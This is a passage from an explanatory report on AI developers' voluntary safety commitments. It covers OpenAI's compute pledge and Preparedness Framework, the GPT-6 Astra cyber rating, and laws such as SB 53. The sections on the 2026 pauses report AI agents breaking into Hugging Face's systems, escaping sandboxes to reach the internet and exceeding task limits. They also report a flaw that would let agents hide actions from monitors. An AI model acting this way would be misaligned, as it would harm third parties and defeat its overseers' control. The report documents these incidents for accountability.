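| First | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% |

Under the less generous reading, OpenAI could keep its promise while giving the research 1/75 of its computing power. Promising a fixed amount isn't unreasonable in itself, since a company can't know how much computing power it will have in four years. But many readers would have taken "20%" to mean a lasting share.

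OpenAI's supply of computing power has grown greatly. In October 2025, it announced a single multiyear deal with the chipmaker AMD for roughly six gigawatts of computing power, about three times the Hoover Dam's generating capacity (Goldman, 2025).

### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever left that month, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI would fold their work into its broader research.

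Leike gave his reasons on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for crucial research.

Four days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but these sources said senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The team published one set of experiments in December 2023, in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

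The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman and the staff forced his return. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. If so, the feud cannot fully explain the problem, because OpenAI's leaders were already putting other work first when they were on good terms with Sutskever.

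One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The 20% might have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI was not yet behind in May 2024, but it had just disbanded the team that expected to use the computing power.

In April 2026, Tech Brew cited a still lower figure from the New Yorker, which found that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, growth in its total computing power could have reduced the team's share to that level by the third or fourth year, but probably not within the ten months the team existed.

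Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Their account is still fairly strong evidence about the team, since it agrees with what Leike said under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on who was meant to receive the computing power.

### How OpenAI restated the pledge

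Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in reply and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. According to Kahn, they wanted to emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical work about future ones.

American senators then asked OpenAI, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, to describe the steps it was taking to provide the 20% or, failing that, to state what percentage it was devoting to safety research. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). In a post on X quoted by NDTV, Altman described the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

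The original announcement partly supports him. OpenAI called the new team its main bet but expected many other teams to contribute, so it had not promised the whole amount to Leike and Sutskever. But it dedicated the computing power to controlling superintelligent AI, and described that work as additional to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT. "Safety efforts across the entire company" could include all of that existing work, so OpenAI might reach 20% by counting things it would have done anyway.

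Altman also left out the words "secured to date", without which the promise would cover a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. He was probably abbreviating, because Kwon's letter still referred to the resources the company had secured by July 2023.

An outsider would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which projects counted toward the pledge, and how much those projects had used to check whether OpenAI had kept it. OpenAI published none of this information. Some employees had access to part of it, but OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never done so and would change the agreements. Kwon told the senators that the company would not enforce the ban on criticism except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other.

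The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI can still describe the pledge as in progress, but its meaning could easily shift. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) estimates that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. This substantial computing power would count towards the pledge under Altman's wording, but mostly not under the 2023 wording, because OpenAI was monitoring current models rather than researching how to control superintelligent ones.

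The pledge appeared in what was partly a job advertisement, so it may still have drawn researchers who would otherwise have worked on something else. But there is little public evidence that it changed how OpenAI used its computing power.

### The Preparedness Framework of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. The cyberattack risk was medium if a model made skilled attackers much faster, for example by halving the time they needed for important tasks. The risk was high if the model could develop valuable new attacks on well-protected systems without human help. It was critical if the model could do this for all software, or could plan and carry out an entirely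 new kind of attack given only a goal.

OpenAI promised to run the same tests on a model with and without safeguards. It could release the model only if every risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. It could develop the model further only if every remaining risk was high or lower, though work to make the model safer could continue. OpenAI also promised to test as often as needed, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled.

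Decisions would go through four stages.

1. The Preparedness team tests the models and sends a report every month.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members come from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides.
4. The board of directors sees the documents and can reverse the decision.

The company's leaders appoint the advisory group and can act without it. The board was the only real check on them, and the document appeared a month after the board fired Altman and then had to take him back. OpenAI also promised to hold a safety drill at least once a year and to have independent auditors review its test results.

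The framework ends with two hypothetical cases. In one, OpenAI discovers that a model in training will probably reach the critical level for cyberattacks within six months. It stops training that model until safeguards can keep the risk at high or below, and an outside auditor confirms that they work before the model passes the threshold. OpenAI had changed the rules by the time it faced a situation much like this one in August 2026.

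### The revision of April 2025

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Cyberattacks, four kinds of weapon, persuasion, autonomy | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, AI that improves itself |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and critical |
| Release | Only if the remaining risk is medium or lower | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
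| Further development | Only if the remaining risk is high or lower | At critical, halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Safety drills | At least yearly | No longer a priority |
| Careless competitors | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards |

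OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives reasons for most of these changes. OpenAI dropped the two lower levels because they had played no part in its decisions. It moved persuasion to its rules on product use, arguing that the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a subject for further research, partly because much of the knowledge needed to study them is classified.

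The company also called its old method of testing safeguards flawed. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, but the result doesn't show what a determined attacker could get out of it. The new version requires a report on how each safeguard works and how robust it is. It also covers the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes inside the company, which the old version barely addressed.

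OpenAI made one threshold stricter. A model now counted as critical for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", whereas before it had to defeat all software. Without this change, OpenAI could have argued in 2026 that its newest model was still only at the high level.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the revision set stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the phrase has no numerical threshold. An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new version clearer and better organised, but pointed out that it generally does not state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment". The 2023 ceiling of "medium" was crude, and OpenAI did the rating itself, but a release above the ceiling would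 have been a clear breach. A breach is much harder to identify under the new wording. SaferAI's researchers ranked the 2025 version second of twelve frameworks.

#### The clause on careless competitors

OpenAI may now adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the high or critical level without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then make the change only if it:

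- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The reasoning is that once a dangerous ability is freely available elsewhere, restricting it tightly in one more product prevents little harm. This can be true of a recipe that anyone can already get, but it is less convincing for cyberattacks, where a second model that is more reliable or cheaper could add many attackers. The last condition is also weaker than it looks, because it is easy to have stronger safeguards than a competitor that has almost none.

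The duty to acknowledge the change is the most useful condition for outsiders, but OpenAI can also take competitors into account in another way. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any release, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models, and OpenAI does not have to announce that a competitor's conduct affected the decision. OpenAI did not invoke the special clause in its account of releasing GPT-6 Astra.

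### The first two thresholds

OpenAI began treating a model as having high capability in biology in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had outlined its preparations a month earlier: stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls. These measures affected what the model would do for its users, but none of them, as OpenAI listed them, limited who could use it.

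OpenAI also prepared early for the risk of cyberattacks, planning as though each new model might reach its "high" threshold. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as having reached that threshold. It trained its models to refuse dangerous requests, added classifiers to catch what the refusals missed, and looked for misuse afterward. It strengthened these protections with each later release. For GPT-5.6, which it also rated high, it added detectors that monitor the model's internal activity.

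In both cases, the threshold led OpenAI to add safeguards but not to withhold the model from the public, which is how the framework is meant to work at this level. As with Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, this makes the threshold's effect hard to separate from ordinary caution.

### GPT-6 Astra and the critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself.

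By 1 September OpenAI was sure, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an account with few privileges.

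Two days later OpenAI began releasing Astra. Selected organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. This was the only one of the three thresholds after which OpenAI clearly limited who could use an ability.

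Ordinary users would notice the safeguards too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the monitoring could mistake legitimate work for an attack and slow, pause or stop it, even when the work had nothing to do with security. Companies are reluctant to interrupt paying customers, so this is some of the better evidence that following the framework required OpenAI to give something up.

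#### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

At the critical level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical standard". It lists required security controls only for models at the high level, so OpenAI had to work out the stricter standard while Astra was in development.

OpenAI did not halt all development. By 18 August, some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements and was continuing, while "a significant number" of other jobs remained on hold. On 28 August, four days before it publicly rated Astra critical, OpenAI restarted a large training run for a future version of the model. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards by then and that the halt had served its purpose. The framework's wording allows this argument because it does not require anyone outside the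 company to approve the standard. On a stricter reading, "halt further development" means all development, and OpenAI should have stopped until it could publish a standard for others to examine.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached critical. On 18 August 2026 it still described the update as future work, and two weeks later it judged Astra under the existing thresholds. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework by then, but the update was meant to settle, under less pressure, the questions that OpenAI ended up settling in less than four weeks. OpenAI's official safety framework under California law is a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

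The safeguards look substantial. OpenAI's *Safety overview* lists stricter isolation and encryption of Astra during development, and protections against harmful cyber actions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards might have caught the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra didn't refuse. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks with tempting shortcuts through the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcuts in 56% of tests and Astra in none, but Astra later attacked targets outside its task in some runs of UK AISI's simulations.

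The framework contains no pass mark for any of these results, so OpenAI's leaders had to use their own judgment, and they decided the results were good enough.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then slowed its research, a step that is easy to confuse with its response to Astra's rating.

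| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training of its newest models for two weeks | Mainly the incident |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | The framework |
| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned training run | Both |
| 3 September | Released Astra with limits on its cyber abilities | The framework |
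| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models | A new incident |
| September | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests |

OpenAI's own accounts of the two-week pause differ slightly. On 18 August it said it had slowed its work because of both the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra. On 1 September it attributed the pause only to the attack. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also connected the pause to a model's escape from its test environment. The incident seems to be the better explanation, because OpenAI began restricting its research systems immediately afterwards.

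The framework's effects are clearest where OpenAI treated Astra differently from its other models. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring whenever any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol could use tools during training or tests. Once it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level, it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra, which caused further delays. OpenAI described the cost of its new security standards as "great" but gave no amount.

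The attack also exposed a gap in the framework. The framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that reaches the high threshold for cyberattacks, but does not make clear whether a test counts as deployment. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the attack, but they were evidently not protecting the test. Before July, OpenAI had not monitored all the training and internal work in which models could use tools. In August it acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

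#### September and October

In September, despite the new controls, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use restarted on 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found ways out of their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors. The escapes showed that OpenAI's environment had still been insecure after the August overhaul.

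Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its tasks. The framework's safeguards against a misbehaving model give OpenAI a reason to hold back such a release, but the company also had other reasons after two embarrassing incidents.

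Neither pause followed from a threshold. The framework's thresholds measure models' capabilities, whereas the incidents involved models' actions and OpenAI's failure to contain them well. OpenAI might have paused in July and September even without the framework, because its agents had broken into another company's systems and it could not be sure they would not do it again. Its later review led it to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

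Outsiders have begun to see more of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new weaknesses in a trial review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier.

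## From promises to law

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own safety frameworks, judged for themselves whether they had followed them, and changed them when they saw fit. The European Union and California have since limited that freedom by requiring the largest developers to have frameworks much like the ones companies promised in Seoul. California can also seek a fine from a company that violates its own framework.

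### The executive order and the G7 code

The first attempt to turn the promises into duties was the executive order on AI that Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In September, when the second group of companies signed the White House commitments, his administration had described itself as moving "urgently on regulatory action", according to a copy of its fact sheet in the Longterm Wiki. The order required developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model to tell the government about it, including how they protected its weights and how it performed in red-team tests. Companies had promised in July to protect weights and run such tests, but not to report the results to the government.

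President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. California later used the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model.

The G7 published its code of conduct on the same day as Biden's order. The code asks developers to test their models, secure them, report publicly on their limits and help users recognise AI-generated content, all of which the White House commitments also cover. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began publishing companies' answers to a standard questionnaire about the code. The OECD doesn't grade the answers, and a company that ignores the code faces no penalty.

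### What survived from the Seoul text

The idea of a published safety framework has carried over into law. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risks". As Stelling and colleagues explain, a provider can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Independent experts finished the code in July 2025. Two months later, California enacted SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

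California's SB 53 explicitly draws on companies' voluntary practice. In its opening findings, legislators noted that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public. The link is less direct in Europe, where the AI Act required the code's drafters to take account of international approaches, and the resulting code uses much of the same vocabulary as the Seoul text.

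California legislators introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required developers to write safety protocols. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their frameworks by then, so those frameworks may have influenced legislators more than the summit did.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
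|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | Publish it by February 2025 | Give it to the AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Thresholds | The point at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" | Measurable levels of risk, with criteria for what is acceptable | Levels of capability that could pose a "catastrophic risk" |
| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights | Meet a stated security goal | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights |
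| Outsiders | Explain their role, if any | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe how the company uses them |
| Halting | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below the thresholds | Go ahead only if the company finds the risk acceptable | No requirement |
| Penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

California's SB 53, like the companies' earlier promises, covers thresholds, mitigations and unreleased model weights. It replaces the vaguer idea of a "severe" risk with a catastrophic one, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law also covers models used only by the developer's staff, which most of the 2023 and 2024 promises left out. Companies must report serious safety incidents to the state and may not retaliate against employees who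 raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

California's law left out some useful wording from the Seoul commitments. The Seoul signatories had agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds and to give "specific examples" of situations that would pose an intolerable risk, according to a copy of the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. They had also agreed to seek outside advice on their thresholds. California requires a company only to describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds.

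#### The promise to halt

The EU code keeps the promise to halt. Signatories may continue to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable under criteria they have already set. If the risks are too high, they must act, for instance by restricting the model or not releasing it. As under the Seoul text, the company makes the first judgement, but it now has to give the AI Office its reasoning.

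Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a power that UK AISI and CAISI lack.

California requires a large developer to explain how it considers risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but does not require it to promise a halt. SB 1047 would have gone much further by barring the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

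A company must obey a firm halt clause only if it writes one into its California framework, so the wording matters more than it did when the frameworks were voluntary.

### How SB 53 works

SB 53 makes the company the author of many of its own legal duties, in five steps.

1. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties.
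2. Each of these larger companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, in the words of the bill's digest on CalMatters. The law lists the subjects to cover, and the company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.
3. The company publishes a report when it releases a new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks.
4. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any significant change within 30 days and give its reasons.
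5. If the company breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The penalty also covers other failures, such as not publishing or updating a framework, not making the required disclosures, or not reporting a serious incident (Steptoe, *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*). Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for raising concerns, which may matter in practice because they are the most likely to know that a company has ignored its own rules.

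SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for the larger developers it covers. They all earn more than $500 million a year, so the fine is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. The EU's maximum is at least fifteen times as large a share of revenue. Several violations could raise the total in California, but a company might still lose more from the embarrassment than from the fines.

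An earlier version of the bill was tougher. According to the California Legislature's analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm. They also dropped a duty to publish risk assessments of models used internally. Companies instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

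### Whether the law rewards vague frameworks

Suppose one company promises outside testers 20 business days with every new model, another promises them time "as appropriate", and both give them four days. The first has probably broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. A lawyer trying to limit the first company's legal risk would tell it to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the non-profit that graded the Seoul signatories, said the law requires companies, at minimum, to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. After scoring the frameworks, they concluded that the documents might work better for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

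xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did weaken their frameworks in the months around SB 53's enactment, but competition explains these changes at least as well as the law does.

A clearer sign that companies are managing their legal exposure is that they write separate documents for legal compliance. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework for California alongside its better-known Preparedness Framework. This separation lets a company keep ambitious promises out of the enforceable document, so it could break a well-publicised promise without violating SB 53.

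The law offers some protection against this. A company must address every subject on the list, so it can't skip a difficult one, and it must give public reasons for significantly weakening its framework. The Seoul text also called for reasons, but xAI ignored it without penalty. The EU code calls for measurable levels of risk, and a company that gave the EU a precise framework and California a vague one would have to explain the difference.

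Public criticism has a similar effect. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to outside ratings when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Even so, SB 53 penalises a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one. Minimum standards for what a framework must contain would reduce this problem, but legislators would have to choose safeguards that researchers are still developing.

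### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The law's first public test came five weeks after it took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as reaching its "high" threshold for cyberattacks. The Midas Project accused the company of releasing the model without the safeguards its own framework required.

According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model that reached its "high" level for cyberattacks.

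OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The company acknowledged that the framework was "ambiguous" on this point, which it had tried to clarify in the safety report released with the model.

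Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had failed to follow its plan or update it before the release. He is not a neutral judge, because Encode was one of three groups behind SB 53, according to another analysis by the California Legislature.

The Midas Project also disputed OpenAI's claim about autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own.

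OpenAI may have always intended this reading, but the timing weakens its case. A company that explains an unclear rule in the same week it first applies it can choose the meaning that suits the product. The duty to follow a framework would mean little if courts accepted such explanations freely, but rejecting them all might punish companies for honest drafting mistakes.

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Until a court interprets a framework, companies and their critics can both claim that its text supports them.

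The dispute was about substance as well as drafting, because the safeguards concerned models that act against their developer's wishes. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. GPT-5.3-Codex may not have been involved, and the missing safeguards might not have prevented the attack, but the incident made the danger less hypothetical.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

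Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York has largely followed it with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish a framework. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and face penalties of up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

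The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban, as California had done with a similar rule, and brought the act much closer to California's law.

Illinois has added an audit requirement that starts in 2028. The other state laws depend largely on what a company reveals about itself, and an audit addresses that weakness. But if a company's own framework is vague, an auditor will still have little to check the company against.

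The state laws may not last, because the Trump administration has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the proposal when AGORA collected its copy in July 2026. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, companies' safety frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States.

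### How the signatories lobbied

Companies that had made similar promises took different positions when legislators tried to make those promises binding. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, whose company xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, supported the bill.

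Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, noting that the bill would formalise practices that it and other leading developers already followed. The law would therefore require little change from Anthropic. The company also had a reason to want it, since competitors would have to take on burdens that Anthropic had already accepted.

OpenAI used voluntary arrangements to argue for a lighter state law. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI already had such an agreement with CAISI. Legislators did not adopt the proposal in that form.

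In Europe, Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies remain subject to the Act, so a company that refuses to sign mainly loses an easy way to show compliance.

Some of the contest moved to elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation. These positions are some evidence of how each company expected to fare under the laws. A signatory that intends to keep a promise loses little when the promise becomes compulsory, unless it objects to the paperwork, the penalties or the loss of freedom to change its mind.

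### Broken promises and consumer law

A government can sometimes act on a broken promise without any AI law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company for deceptive practices if the company makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The company need not have signed a contract. In 2014, for example, the messaging company Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear.

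An AI company that tells customers it tests every model before release, and doesn't, could face a similar case. But many of the commitments would make poor evidence:

- The promise has to be definite, which the White House clause on privacy is not.
- It has to matter to consumers. A customer may care whether a chatbot protects private data but know nothing about a framework's threshold for research on AI.
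- The company must have misled people. Anthropic announced publicly that it was dropping its pause promise, so customers who read the new policy had no reason to rely on the old one.

The remedy is also slow, because the FTC usually has to obtain an order against a company first, and can then seek civil penalties if the company breaks it.

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). It had reportedly been under way for months, and the agency had not announced any violation by the next day (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

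In October the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and content about privacy policies. An unnamed source told Axios that the agency also planned to seek testimony from top executives. Investigators may want the marketing materials so they can compare what the companies told customers with what they did. These reports don't show that the FTC is examining the 2023 and 2024 commitments in particular.

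State officials have similar powers. The day before news of the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, claiming it had violated consumer protection laws.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed another set of voluntary promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and all but xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the first companies to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord.

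The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four measures. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways";
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
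3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. When asked, Trump said it was "morally" binding. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An executive order that Trump signed the same day has legal force, but it mostly requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

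| Subject in 2023 | White House commitments, 2023 | The four measures of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming before release | Monitoring during training and deployment, with an outside assessment of the controls |
| Information sharing | A forum, and work towards exchanges with companies and governments | None, though the companies will meet to set standards |
| Model weights | Secure storage, limited access and protection against insiders | None |
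| Reports of flaws by outsiders | Bounties, contests or prizes | None |
| Labelling | Watermarks or provenance data for images and sound | None |
| Public reports | Capabilities, limitations, safety tests and effects on fairness | None; auditors report to a board committee |
| Societal risks | Research on bias and privacy, and protection of children | None |
| Society's challenges | Support for work on problems such as cancer and climate change | None |

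The 2026 text is much narrower. It leaves out most of what the 2023 signatories promised on ethical questions, including bias, privacy and children. Laws now cover only some of the missing subjects, such as labelling.

The accord, however, calls for more oversight than the 2023 commitments did. Those required outside experts to probe a model, but nobody had to check whether the company's own safeguards were working. Board oversight would also be new for most of the six, at least on paper, since in 2025 only OpenAI's framework gave a board committee a strong role.

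The outside auditor is the most promising measure, but the companies keep a good deal of control over it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. The auditor reports to the board committee, and there is no promise that the public will see the findings. If the auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the committee must make sure the company fixes the problem, but none of the four measures requires the company to delay a model.

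The accord may acquire some legal weight over time. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. In a negligence case, for instance, a court might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did. The signatories acknowledged that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense.

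#### What has happened since

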